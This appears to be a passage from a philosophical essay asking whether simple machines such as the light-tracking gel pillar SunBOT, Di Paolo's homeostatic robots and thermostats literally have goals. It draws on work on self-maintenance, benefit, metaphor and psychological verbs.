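He simulated wheeled robots, each with two light sensors and a small network of artificial neurons that drove its motors. An evolutionary search repeatedly copied the best networks with small random changes. The search scored each robot on how well it approached a series of lamps and how well its neurons kept their activity within a middle range. Whenever a neuron became too active or too quiet, its connections changed in strength until its activity returned to that range.

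Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened during the search. The robots at first steered away from the lamps, but in the successful cases they eventually approached them again with the sensors still swapped. The swap had pushed neurons out of their range, so their connections kept changing until the activity settled. Because the search had favoured networks whose activity was settled while the robot approached lamps, a robot whose network settled again was likely to approach lamps again.

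Holt's imaginary swimmer could not do this. If someone crossed its connections, it would flee from light permanently. Di Paolo's robots also come closer than SunBOT to passing Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, because they changed their rule of behaviour after their movements began to have different effects. However, they responded to the state of their own neurons, not to whether they were getting nearer to a lamp.

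The experiment does not show that recovering mattered to the robots. Di Paolo chose the range of activity, and leaving it did not damage a neuron. A network could settle while its robot drove in circles far from any lamp, and nothing would then push the robot to look for one. Di Paolo did not claim that these robots had purposes of their own, but he suggested that habits might bring robots closer to having them, because a habit is a pattern of behaviour that keeps itself going by being repeated.

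### Goals within a way of life

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, build a theory of goals on this idea. They begin with the heart, whose function they say is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and veins need blood to keep going, and the heart needs them in turn. This explains the function by the body's present organisation, without referring to natural selection.

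Habits can depend on one another in a similar way. A single habit reinforces itself, since each repetition makes the next more likely. Barandiaran and Rama think that one habit alone is more like a parasite than a subject. But an animal has many habits that support one another and together make up a way of life that can thrive or fall apart. The animal's most general goal is to keep that way of life going, and its other goals are means to this.

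They illustrate this with someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite type of glass. There is none in the fridge, the pantry or the nearest shop, so the guest tries a café. The guest wants the drink in order to feel at ease among friends. If every way of getting it failed, the guest would have to find some other way to feel at ease.

Barandiaran and Rama set conditions for the whole course of an action, from how it begins to what follows from success or failure. They do this because they reject the simpler view that a goal is whatever state a system settles into. On that view, a system could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Bedau's crooked pillar raises the same difficulty.

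They illustrate the conditions with an experiment that the psychologist Jean Piaget made famous, with infants between 8 and 12 months old. An adult hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant looks for it at A. The table compares what researchers know about infants with what SunBOT does.

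| Condition | The infant | SunBOT |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour begins because of the goal | sets off to find the hidden toy | bends when light heats one side |
| It corrects for disturbances | changes course if someone moves the box at A | bends again if someone moves the lamp |
| It can find another way | gets round slopes and stairs in other experiments | can only keep bending |
| Success leads to something else | plays with the toy | stays as it is |
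| Failure has consequences | looks at the adult, tries again or gives up | none |

Barandiaran and Rama explain the infant's error as a conflict between the habit of going to A and the memory of seeing the toy hidden at B. Going to A is a mistake whatever the experimenter wants, because the infant is looking for the toy and won't find it there. SunBOT has only one way of responding, so its bending cannot conflict with anything else it does. On this account, the crooked pillar makes no mistake of its own, even if it disappoints its makers.

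The condition about success is less convincing. Barandiaran and Rama doubt that behaviour is directed at a goal if it simply continues after the goal has been reached. That makes sense for errands, which end, but not for goals of keeping something steady, such as staying upright on a moving bus. If facing the lamp is a goal at all, it is one of keeping something steady, so SunBOT's failure to move on to something else is weak evidence that it lacks a goal. A stronger reason for denying it a goal is that failure has no consequences for the robot.

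They accept that people may call a machine "goal-directed" when it heads for an end its designer set, but they don't regard it as "genuinely teleological". Part of their disagreement with the feedback account is therefore about words. Both sides could agree that SunBOT corrects itself and that the gel has nothing at stake in doing so.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness and agency. They call a system autonomous if it keeps renewing the structures that make its own activity possible, while matter and energy pass through it. They call it goal-directed if it tends to keep or recover the conditions it needs to survive. To be an agent, it must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. A cell-like system that rebuilt itself but could not sense anything outside would be autonomous without being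 an agent.

López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness as something that an autonomous organisation does, so a goal assigned from outside does not meet their condition. On this definition, a thermostat is not goal-directed, because it corrects itself but does not renew its own parts. They argue that returning to a stable state is too weak a test, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable behaviour. This is a good reason to look for a further condition, but to show that the condition should be survival, they also need the claim that success and failure must be success and failure for the system itself.

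### A flame, a robot and a decaying gel

A candle flame seems to keep itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. The flame can also go out, so in some sense its existence is at stake. If that were enough for having a goal, the flame would have the goal of burning.

López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a candle flame is not autonomous because it doesn't produce or repair what sustains it. A candle maker supplied the wick, and the flame uses it up. The flame also doesn't change its behavior when the wax runs low. In 2005, Di Paolo made this kind of change a separate requirement called adaptivity, which is the ability of a system to detect that it is approaching breakdown and act in time to avoid it. Without such a requirement, those who base goals on self-maintenance would find it hard to exclude flames, and some philosophers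 are willing to say that flames and hurricanes have a good of their own.

Suppose a wheeled robot runs on solar power and heads for the brightest part of the room whenever its battery falls below 20%. Unlike the flame, it responds to a threat before the threat stops it. But a flat battery would only end the robot's activity. Its motors and casing would survive, and anyone could restart it by carrying it to a window. We could make the loss permanent by adding a part that melts the circuits when the battery is empty. But that part would not change how the robot steers, and it would be odd if adding it were enough to give the robot a goal.

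A defender can answer that the added part has nothing to do with how the robot is organised. An organism that stops eating falls apart because its materials need constant renewal, not because a separate device kills it. The robot would have to depend on its own activity as thoroughly as an organism does.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building machines whose own survival is at stake. They observe that engineers often think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They suggest that an intelligent agent should have an overriding goal of its own, self-preservation. Living bodies preserve themselves by homeostasis, which keeps conditions such as temperature within survivable limits. The proposed machine would sense dangers to its existence and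 would have to develop feelings to guide the behaviour that keeps it safe, according to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. Soft materials appealed to Man and Damasio because they could give a robot a vulnerable body with sensors throughout it.

Their 2019 paper describes a kind of machine but does not report building one. With Hartmut Neven, they tested part of the idea in software in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They trained artificial neural networks to recognise pictures of digits or clothes. What a network recognised could raise or lower the rate at which its own neurons learned, so a wrong answer could damage its ability to learn. These networks performed better than ordinary ones when the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, especially when the labels changed fastest. This shows that vulnerability can be useful to a learner,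 but not that the network had anything to lose in Jonas's sense, since the researchers decided what would help or harm it and the network did not produce or repair the computer it ran on.

Schomaker's many-limbed robot can relearn how to move after damage, but reaching the light does not repair it. For a machine whose survival depends on reaching the light, we can imagine a version of SunBOT whose polymer links slowly break and re-form only when light strikes its tip. Let s be the share of links that are intact and e the angle between the tip and the lamp. Suppose the gel loses a tenth of its remaining links every hour, while light striking the tip head-on restores 8% of the full number. At an angle, the tip receives less light, so

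next s = 0.9s + 0.08 cos e.

If the angle stays the same, s settles at 0.8 cos e, where losses equal repairs. Suppose the pillar can no longer bend once fewer than half its links are intact. If it started with 80% of its links intact, this is what would happen to it.

| Where the tip points | Share of links in the long run | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| straight at the lamp | 80% | it goes on bending |
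| 10° to one side | 79% | it goes on bending |
| 60° to one side | 40% | it can no longer bend after 14 hours |
| anywhere, with the lamp off | 0% | it can no longer bend after 5 hours |

The pillar keeps its ability to bend as long as the error stays below about 51 degrees. This limit comes from how the gel decays and recovers, so it would also apply to a pillar that formed by accident. A tip that always settled ten degrees to one side would do no harm, but at sixty degrees the pillar would lose its ability to bend. A stake in the outcome can therefore explain how a pillar might go wrong, which the feedback account alone could not.

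But if we put the decaying gel next to the original SunBOT and moved the lamp, both would follow it through the same effects of heat and shade, and an observer could watch for hours without finding a difference. If the decaying gel's behaviour is directed at facing the light, it is hard to see why SunBOT's is not, because the decay plays no part in the steering. The decay gives the gel something to gain from facing the light, but the gel would turn towards the light even if it did not decay.

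Supporters of Di Paolo's requirement can reply that the decaying gel does not have a goal either. It bends the same way whether its links are intact or nearly gone, and it cannot make new polymer. They might accept a gel that turned to the light only when it was running short of links, as an animal eats when it is hungry. That gel's need for links would help control its behaviour, whereas no need helps control SunBOT's behaviour.

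### Good for whom?

Bedau also thinks that a goal requires a benefit, but he doesn't require the benefit to go to the machine. He says the marble in the bowl has no goal because its movement has no benefit. He then imagines two cases in which it does. In one, a creature keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. In the other, people use a marble in a bowl to measure how steady a surface is. The marble moves as it did before, but its movement now serves a goal, and the marble and bowl are part of a goal-directed system.

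He rules out the explanation that they have goals simply because they have become part of something complicated. A solar system with many planets, moons and comets might contain a simple system that settles into balance without either one having a goal.

In Bedau's sense, something is good for a thing if it promotes interests that the thing has regardless of what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant even though the plant presumably has no feelings about it. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water to last, but the water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. Bedau says that explaining this difference would require a theory of value, which he does not provide. He thinks we can investigate a plant's health like any other fact about nature, so he doesn't think that bringing in value makes goals a matter of opinion.

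By this definition, facing the light is good for the people who use SunBOT to collect energy, not for SunBOT itself, just as the governor on a steam engine benefits the people who use the engine. Bedau counts benefits to users, so a SunBOT in a working solar collector is part of a goal-directed system. The accidental duplicate in its pool is not part of one until the walker adopts it, which is the same awkward result that the selected-effect account gave.

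What counts as a benefit is also a problem. Bedau denies that someone can give a marble a goal merely by caring whether it returns to the bottom of its bowl. But if a prisoner finds comfort in watching a marble settle, the settling benefits her, and it still seems wrong to say that the marble is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau can answer that value is only part of what is missing, as he already says, but then he would need to explain what else is missing.

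An outcome can be a goal without being good for anyone. A torpedo may turn round and home in on the ship that fired it, which helps neither the crew nor, if the war is already over, their former enemies. The ship is still clearly its target. Bedau could say that the guidance system is usually of value to the torpedo's users, but this better explains why the torpedo has the system than where it is going.

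SunBOT may have interests after all. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, describes a "central dogma" of environmental ethics, according to which organisms have goods of their own that deserve moral consideration and artefacts do not. Synthetic organisms are both, which makes the dogma hard to maintain. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, argue that an organism without a mind has a good of its own because natural selection has organised it towards certain ends. They find no grounds for denying that a synthetic organism has a good of the same kind. But people also organise ordinary artefacts towards ends, so it is hard to limit the argument to organisms. Basl and Sandler accept that artefacts have a good of their own too, and defend this conclusion despite its drawbacks.

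If a thing can have a good of its own because its makers organised it for a purpose, then SunBOT has something at stake, because it was made to face the light. A crooked tip would be bad for SunBOT itself as well as for its owner. But a corkscrew would also have a good of its own, even though it pursues nothing. So having a good of its own cannot be enough to give a thing a goal, and we would still need something like feedback to distinguish SunBOT from the corkscrew.

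Someone who wants to deny that artefacts such as corkscrews and SunBOT have a good can drop the appeal to history. If a bacterium has a good because it maintains itself, then a synthetic bacterium that does the same has one too, while corkscrews and SunBOT do not. Basl opposes abandoning history, as the title of his paper makes clear. One difficulty is that flames also seem to maintain themselves, so defenders of this view need a further requirement, such as adaptivity.

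### Goals that do nothing for survival

Organisms often pursue things that do not keep them alive. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and many salmon die soon after they spawn. Someone who thinks goals require a stake might say that the bee's behaviour maintains its colony. But then the goal seems to belong to the colony, although the individual bee flew at the intruder and changed direction when the intruder ran.

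Barandiaran and Rama have a better answer for people, because on their account people can protect a way of life as well as a body. A hunger striker may damage her health to stay faithful to her beliefs. Their own example is a musician who dreams of playing in a famous concert hall that no longer exists. The dream cannot come true, but it still shapes the musician's training and hopes.

This answer is harder to apply to someone who wants to change her way of life. A woman who gives up smoking, leaves her job and moves abroad is trying to end many of her habits. A defender of the account can say that she is preserving something deeper, such as her view of herself. But if every change counts as preserving something deeper, the claim that goals serve self-maintenance no longer rules out any goal.

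Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, raises a related objection from biology. She thinks a model that considers only how a stable organisation maintains itself does give purpose a place in nature, but defines purpose too narrowly, as no more than keeping the body going. Such a model has difficulty explaining development, since a tadpole must change its organisation to become a frog. She thinks a model that includes regulation, and so allows for purposeful change, is more promising. The broader model would do little to support attributing goals to SunBOT, because SunBOT's feedback regulates how far the pillar bends, but the pillar cannot alter its own organisation.

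A more basic objection is that the self-maintenance view defines goals by something that only living things have. If having a goal means acting to maintain oneself as an organism does, then saying that SunBOT has no goal only repeats that it is not alive, which we already knew. Defenders can fairly reply that their condition requires neither cells nor evolution, so a machine could meet it. Nicholson would accept a cell built from scratch, and a robot that really had to renew its own body might also qualify.

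The reply shows that the condition is not limited to living things by definition, but it doesn't show that every goal must meet it. Suppose a creature that could not die or be harmed set out to count the stars. It would have nothing to lose by miscounting, yet counting the stars would plainly be its goal. A defender of the condition might say that the creature would be disappointed if it lost count. That would give it a stake in what it cared about rather than in its own existence, and a theory of self-maintenance would not explain where that kind of stake came from.

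## When "aims at" and "seeks" are literal

People who think a goal requires something at stake will say that SunBOT only figuratively aims at the lamp. Its makers, Qian and colleagues, are less cautious and write that the pillar "detects" the light and "aims" at it. They also found that light can straighten a contorted pillar, and they credit the pillar with "adaptive learning". Few readers will take all three terms equally seriously, so we need a way to tell which are literally true.

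### What makes a verb a metaphor

The philosopher Carrie Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, contrasts the verbs "pirouette" and "rotate". We hear "the Earth pirouettes around the Sun" as a metaphor, because pirouetting is something ballet dancers do. But "rotates" literally describes both the Earth and a pirouetting dancer.

People who use a word metaphorically don't accept everything that normally follows from it. Someone who says that the Earth pirouettes accepts that it turns but not that it has toes. A literal statement can still be false, because the speaker may accept what normally follows and be wrong. For example, someone who seriously claims that SunBOT learns is speaking literally but is mistaken.

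Three tests help to show whether a verb is literally true of a machine:

1. **Replacement:** can we use a plainer phrase without losing a prediction?
2. **Error:** can the thing miss or get something wrong?
3. **Inference:** do the usual inferences hold, especially that the thing would act otherwise if its target moved?

The replacement test is the weakest. We could replace "water" with "H₂O" and lose no predictions, but "water" is not a metaphor. The test can show that a word is useful, but it can't show that the word is a metaphor. The inference test matters most, because a speaker who uses a word as a metaphor doesn't accept the inferences it usually supports.

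### From a stone to a traveller

In 1651 Thomas Hobbes mocked the university philosophers of his day for saying that heavy things sink because of "an endeavour to be below", as if stones "had a desire". Kodaj (2023) quotes the passage in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* and discusses an example from John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan that shows what is wrong with the idea. Someone drops a stone above a well, with a bucket in the way. The stone would get nearer to the centre of the Earth by going round the bucket, but it falls into the bucket instead.

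One inference does hold for the stone, which would fall the other way if the Earth were on its other side. But it wouldn't go round the bucket, as a person who wanted to get down the well would. Even "aims at the ground" claims too much, because nothing in a falling stone cancels a sideways push. The Moon has been falling towards the Earth for billions of years, but its sideways motion has kept it from hitting. A marble in honey does return from a push in any direction, though it is only settling, so the inference test can't replace the earlier distinction between settling and using a controlled supply of energy.

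"Aims at" fits a thermostat better than it fits the stone. If someone changes the setting, the thermostat heats the room to the new temperature. It can also register the wrong temperature, since heat from a lamp just below it will keep the boiler off even when the room is cold. But it won't shut an open window, as a person trying to keep the room warm would.

SunBOT follows a moving lamp and falls short of one that is too dim. We can predict this at least as well by describing heat and shade as by using the word "aims".

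In practice, we can't describe a woman trying to catch a train, or someone ducking a brick, any more plainly than that. We can predict that the woman will take a taxi if her bus doesn't come, change platforms if she hears an announcement, and turn back if the railway cancels the train.

| Sentence | Can a plainer phrase replace it? | Can the thing go wrong? | Do the usual inferences hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
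| The stone wants to be below | yes | no | hardly any |
| The thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 °C | yes | yes, if a lamp warms it | some |
| SunBOT aims at the lamp | yes | yes, if the lamp is too dim | most |
| The woman is trying to catch a train | not in practice | yes, she may go to the wrong platform | yes |

These results depend on the verb as well as on the thing. SunBOT passes with some verbs and fails with others.

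| Verb | What we would normally expect | Does SunBOT do it? |
|---|---|---|
| detects the light | it reacts to light and can give a false alarm | yes, and a warm wire would be a false alarm |
| tracks the light | its direction changes with the light's | yes |
| aims at the light | it also turns back if something knocks it out of line | yes, if no other heat source interferes |
| seeks the light | it searches when there is no light | no, it stands straight in the dark |
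| wants the light | it tries another way if the first one fails | no |
| learns | it responds differently next time | no |

So "aims" is close to literal for SunBOT, but "seeks" is not. "Seeks" fits Hou and colleagues' free-swimming gel better, because the gel gets through obstacles on its way to a light, although that is not the same as searching in the dark.

Moving the target can also show which of two sentences is literal. Some plankton change their depth during the day. Larry Wright pointed out that experimenters can use artificial lights to show that the plankton are keeping the light around them constant. Okasha adds that the behaviour probably evolved for a benefit correlated with light level, such as avoiding predators. "They keep to dim water" is therefore literally true. "They are hiding from fish" explains why the behaviour is useful, but it isn't literal, because the plankton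 would respond to the lights even in a tank with no fish.

### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, defended applying much stronger words than "aims" to machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that we can legitimately say a machine believes or wants something if this "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". He treated usefulness separately, and considered such a statement useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

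His best examples are computer programs. Even an engineer with the complete code usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and simulating the program together with its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. The engineer may find a fault sooner by asking what the program wrongly takes to be true, then looking in the code for the cause. These reasons barely apply to SunBOT, because anyone can see how far the pillar has bent, and its mechanism is easy to follow.

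McCarthy nevertheless ascribed beliefs to thermostats, partly as a provocation. He said that a simple thermostat can believe the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and that its goal is for the room to be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he found them useful at home. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

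In that house, "believed", "tried" and "couldn't" distinguished faults that needed different repairs. SunBOT's makers could use "detects" and "aims" in the same way. If a pillar fails to face the lamp, it may have too little gold to detect the light, or it may detect the light but have gel that can't shrink.

The thermostat's belief falls short of McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy, though. If a woman believes that the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a jumper, complain or ask who left the door open, but if the thermostat "believes" it, we expect only that the boiler will be on. McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, so he could fairly reply that a thing with three possible beliefs has fewer uses for each. But "believes" still gives us much less information about the thermostat than about the woman. "Aims" loses less information, because we can infer where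 either a pillar or a photographer's assistant aiming at a lamp will point when the lamp moves.

### From fruit flies to gel

Biologists now routinely write that plants decide and neurons prefer. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor argued that we should read such claims literally, with each verb referring to the same capacity as it does in people. *1. The Problem* limits the argument to peer-reviewed research, excluding popular science. A claim meant literally can still be false. If it turned out that fruit flies do not decide anything, "fruit flies decide" would be false, not figurative.

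Part of her argument is about verbs in general. In WordNet, a large database of English words, nouns form hierarchies of 15 or more levels, from broad to specific, while verbs rarely have more than four. She argues that verbs also extend more easily than nouns to new kinds of object, as "rotate" does from dancers to planets. If "decide" applied only to people, it should behave like "pirouette", but she finds that psychological verbs don't behave that way.

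This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the thing that tracks has cells, which makes it easier to accept that a gel can literally track a light. But it supports only a default reading. To find out whether a particular thing decides or prefers, we need evidence about that thing.

In *2. The Evidence*, Figdor's case that fruit flies decide relies on a mathematical model of choice that Roger Ratcliff first developed from data on people. In the model, evidence for two options builds up until it reaches a threshold, and then the person chooses. When the evidence is noisy, people can choose quickly or accurately but not both. The same model fits fruit flies, which Figdor takes as strong evidence, though not proof, that they decide too.

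SunBOT's behaviour looks a little like a build-up to a threshold. Its lit side warms until it passes 32 °C, and the pillar takes from a few seconds to hundreds of seconds to bend 90 degrees, depending on the lamp's power. But Qian and colleagues' model describes heat, water and stretching, and none of its quantities represents a choice. An experimenter could place a pillar between two flickering lamps of almost equal brightness and see whether faster responses led to more errors, though the pillar might simply lean somewhere between the lamps.

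Even if an equation fits a system's behavior well, that would not settle whether "seeks" applies to the system literally. Figdor mentions that equations for the numbers of predators and prey have been useful for wages and jobs, which are not literally predators and prey. The equation for a marble in honey also fits a machine that regulates room temperature. Two systems that share an equation share a structure, but we still have to find out which words apply to both.

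Figdor told a reader who asked about electronic components that she had argued only for biological creatures. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she calls this restriction "empirical, not conceptual or logical" and thinks that advances in AI may end it. Her view therefore allows "the gel decides" to be literal, but she offers no evidence that it is true.

Others think that such verbs have more than one literal sense. According to *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), most of these scientific uses extend existing senses of the words, and those senses may concern only behaviour. This account fits "seek" well, since engineers talk about heat-seeking missiles without suggesting that a missile wants heat.

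In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor objects that people who distinguish a human sense from a lesser one usually assume that humans are the standard. We don't have to assume this with SunBOT, because we can put people, flies and pillars in the dark and see which of them search. A review of *Pieces of Mind* adds that a capacity can differ from ours without being inferior, as with the different kinds of memory psychologists find in different species.

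Another, more modest view is that such words are useful shorthand. In Okasha's example, biologists explain why a female rat kills her malformed young by saying that she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. They mean that natural selection favoured rats that did this, regardless of what the rats know. Some readers may think that "SunBOT aims at the lamp" is shorthand too.

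But shorthand can also be literal. "The water is boiling" is short for a long account of molecules, and it is literally true. The sentence about the rat would probably be false if taken literally, whereas the sentence about SunBOT correctly describes where the pillar will point.

### A new word for biologists

In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh complained that biologists would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, to avoid saying that it came ashore to lay them. They were afraid of implying that a later event causes an earlier one. Pittendrigh thought that describing behaviour as directed towards an end did not imply this, and he coined "teleonomic" so that biologists could describe behaviour that way without seeming to accept the older doctrine. As Okasha explains, the word also distinguished the directed behaviour of organisms from the discredited idea that evolution follows a plan.

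Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist who adopted the term, gave an example that resembles the replacement test. He compared saying that "the wood thrush migrates in the fall in order to escape" the northern winter with saying that it migrates "and thereby escapes" the winter. He thought the second version left out an important point, that a program governs the migration.

Mayr therefore reserved "teleonomic" for systems that run on a program of coded information, such as DNA. SunBOT has no program, so by his definition it is not teleonomic. Pittendrigh had wanted the word to cover all end-directed systems. By that definition, SunBOT is teleonomic if its behaviour is directed at an end, which is the point in dispute.

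Mayr's definition has problems even within biology. Ernest Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed but doesn't seem to have a goal. Okasha adds that genes respond to their surroundings too much for the genome to be a fixed set of instructions, and he considers the program "at best a metaphor". Biologists had adopted the new word to avoid misleading language, but Mayr defined it with another figure of speech. The philosopher David Hull joked in 1982 that they had merely renamed teleology. The new word did help biologists discuss directed behaviour without implying backward causation or a plan in evolution, but it gave them no way to identify which systems have goals.

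### Seeing goals in triangles

People readily see goals, even where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle that has a flap like a door. They showed it to 34 people and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. Nearly all the others wrote about living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another.

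In 2005 Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon reported a similar readiness in five-month-old infants. The infants repeatedly watched a box move by itself towards one of two objects. The experimenters then swapped the objects' positions. The infants looked longer when the box went to the old position, which now held the other object, than when it went to the first object in its new position. Infants generally look longer at what they don't expect, so they seem to have expected the box to keep going to its original target.

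The infants might just have been interested to see the box beside a different object. To check this, Luo and Baillargeon showed other infants the box moving towards an object when there was nothing else to approach. When a second object appeared later, these infants looked for about the same time whichever object the box went to. Infants seem to see a preference only when the box has had an alternative.

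These infants were in effect using the inference test, since they expected the box to behave differently when its target moved. But the experimenters had decided in advance where the box would go. It had no tendency of its own to follow either object, just as the triangles in the film were not trying to fight.

Okasha sees findings like these as one reason to suspect that we project goals onto nature. A tadpole's growth and a firefly's display may have nothing in common except that both remind us of someone pursuing an aim. Scientists and philosophers may have this bias too.

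This is a good reason to distrust the impression that SunBOT is reaching for the light, but it doesn't show that the impression is wrong. People sometimes see faces in clouds, but most of the faces they see are real. The audience in 1944 would have seen the same goals if the shapes had been the shadows of actors who really were chasing one another. So we can't tell from the impression alone whether a goal is there. We learn more by disturbing the system. Viewers couldn't move a target in Heider and Simmel's film to see whether a triangle would follow it, but anyone in the laboratory can move SunBOT's lamp.

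### A goal without a mind

Researchers disagree about SunBOT partly because they use "goal-directed" in two senses. Mayr and Nagel used it for much instinctive behaviour, such as an insect's flight towards light. Many psychologists use it only for behaviour that comes from something like a belief and a desire.

Okasha reports that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for the narrower sense of "goal-directed". First, the animal must stop working for a reward it no longer values. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after being conditioned not to value the food, the pressing is only a habit. Second, the animal must be able to learn when a different action starts to bring the reward. SunBOT meets neither criterion, so its behaviour is not goal-directed in the psychologists' sense, but neither is the insect's.

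Hunting spiders of the genus Portia show that one sense can apply without the other. They make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and before setting out they seem to survey the route. Experiments suggest that a spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, rather than by planning. If so, it is false that the spider is planning a route, but still true that it is making for its prey.

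Andrew Woodfield, a philosopher whom Okasha discusses, would say this gives too little weight to the mind. He held that our core concept of a goal involves wanting, and that we extend it to other things if they have an inner state enough like a want. SunBOT has no such state, so on his view it could have a goal only figuratively.

Woodfield may be right that we first learn what a goal is from our own wants. But Figdor points out that we also learn what vision is from our own case, and we accept that a mantis shrimp really sees, though its eyes are very different from ours. Similarly, "aims at" could come from human action and still be literally true of something with no beliefs, desires or experiences. SunBOT, a piece of gel, can aim at the lamp in this sense whether or not it has experiences.
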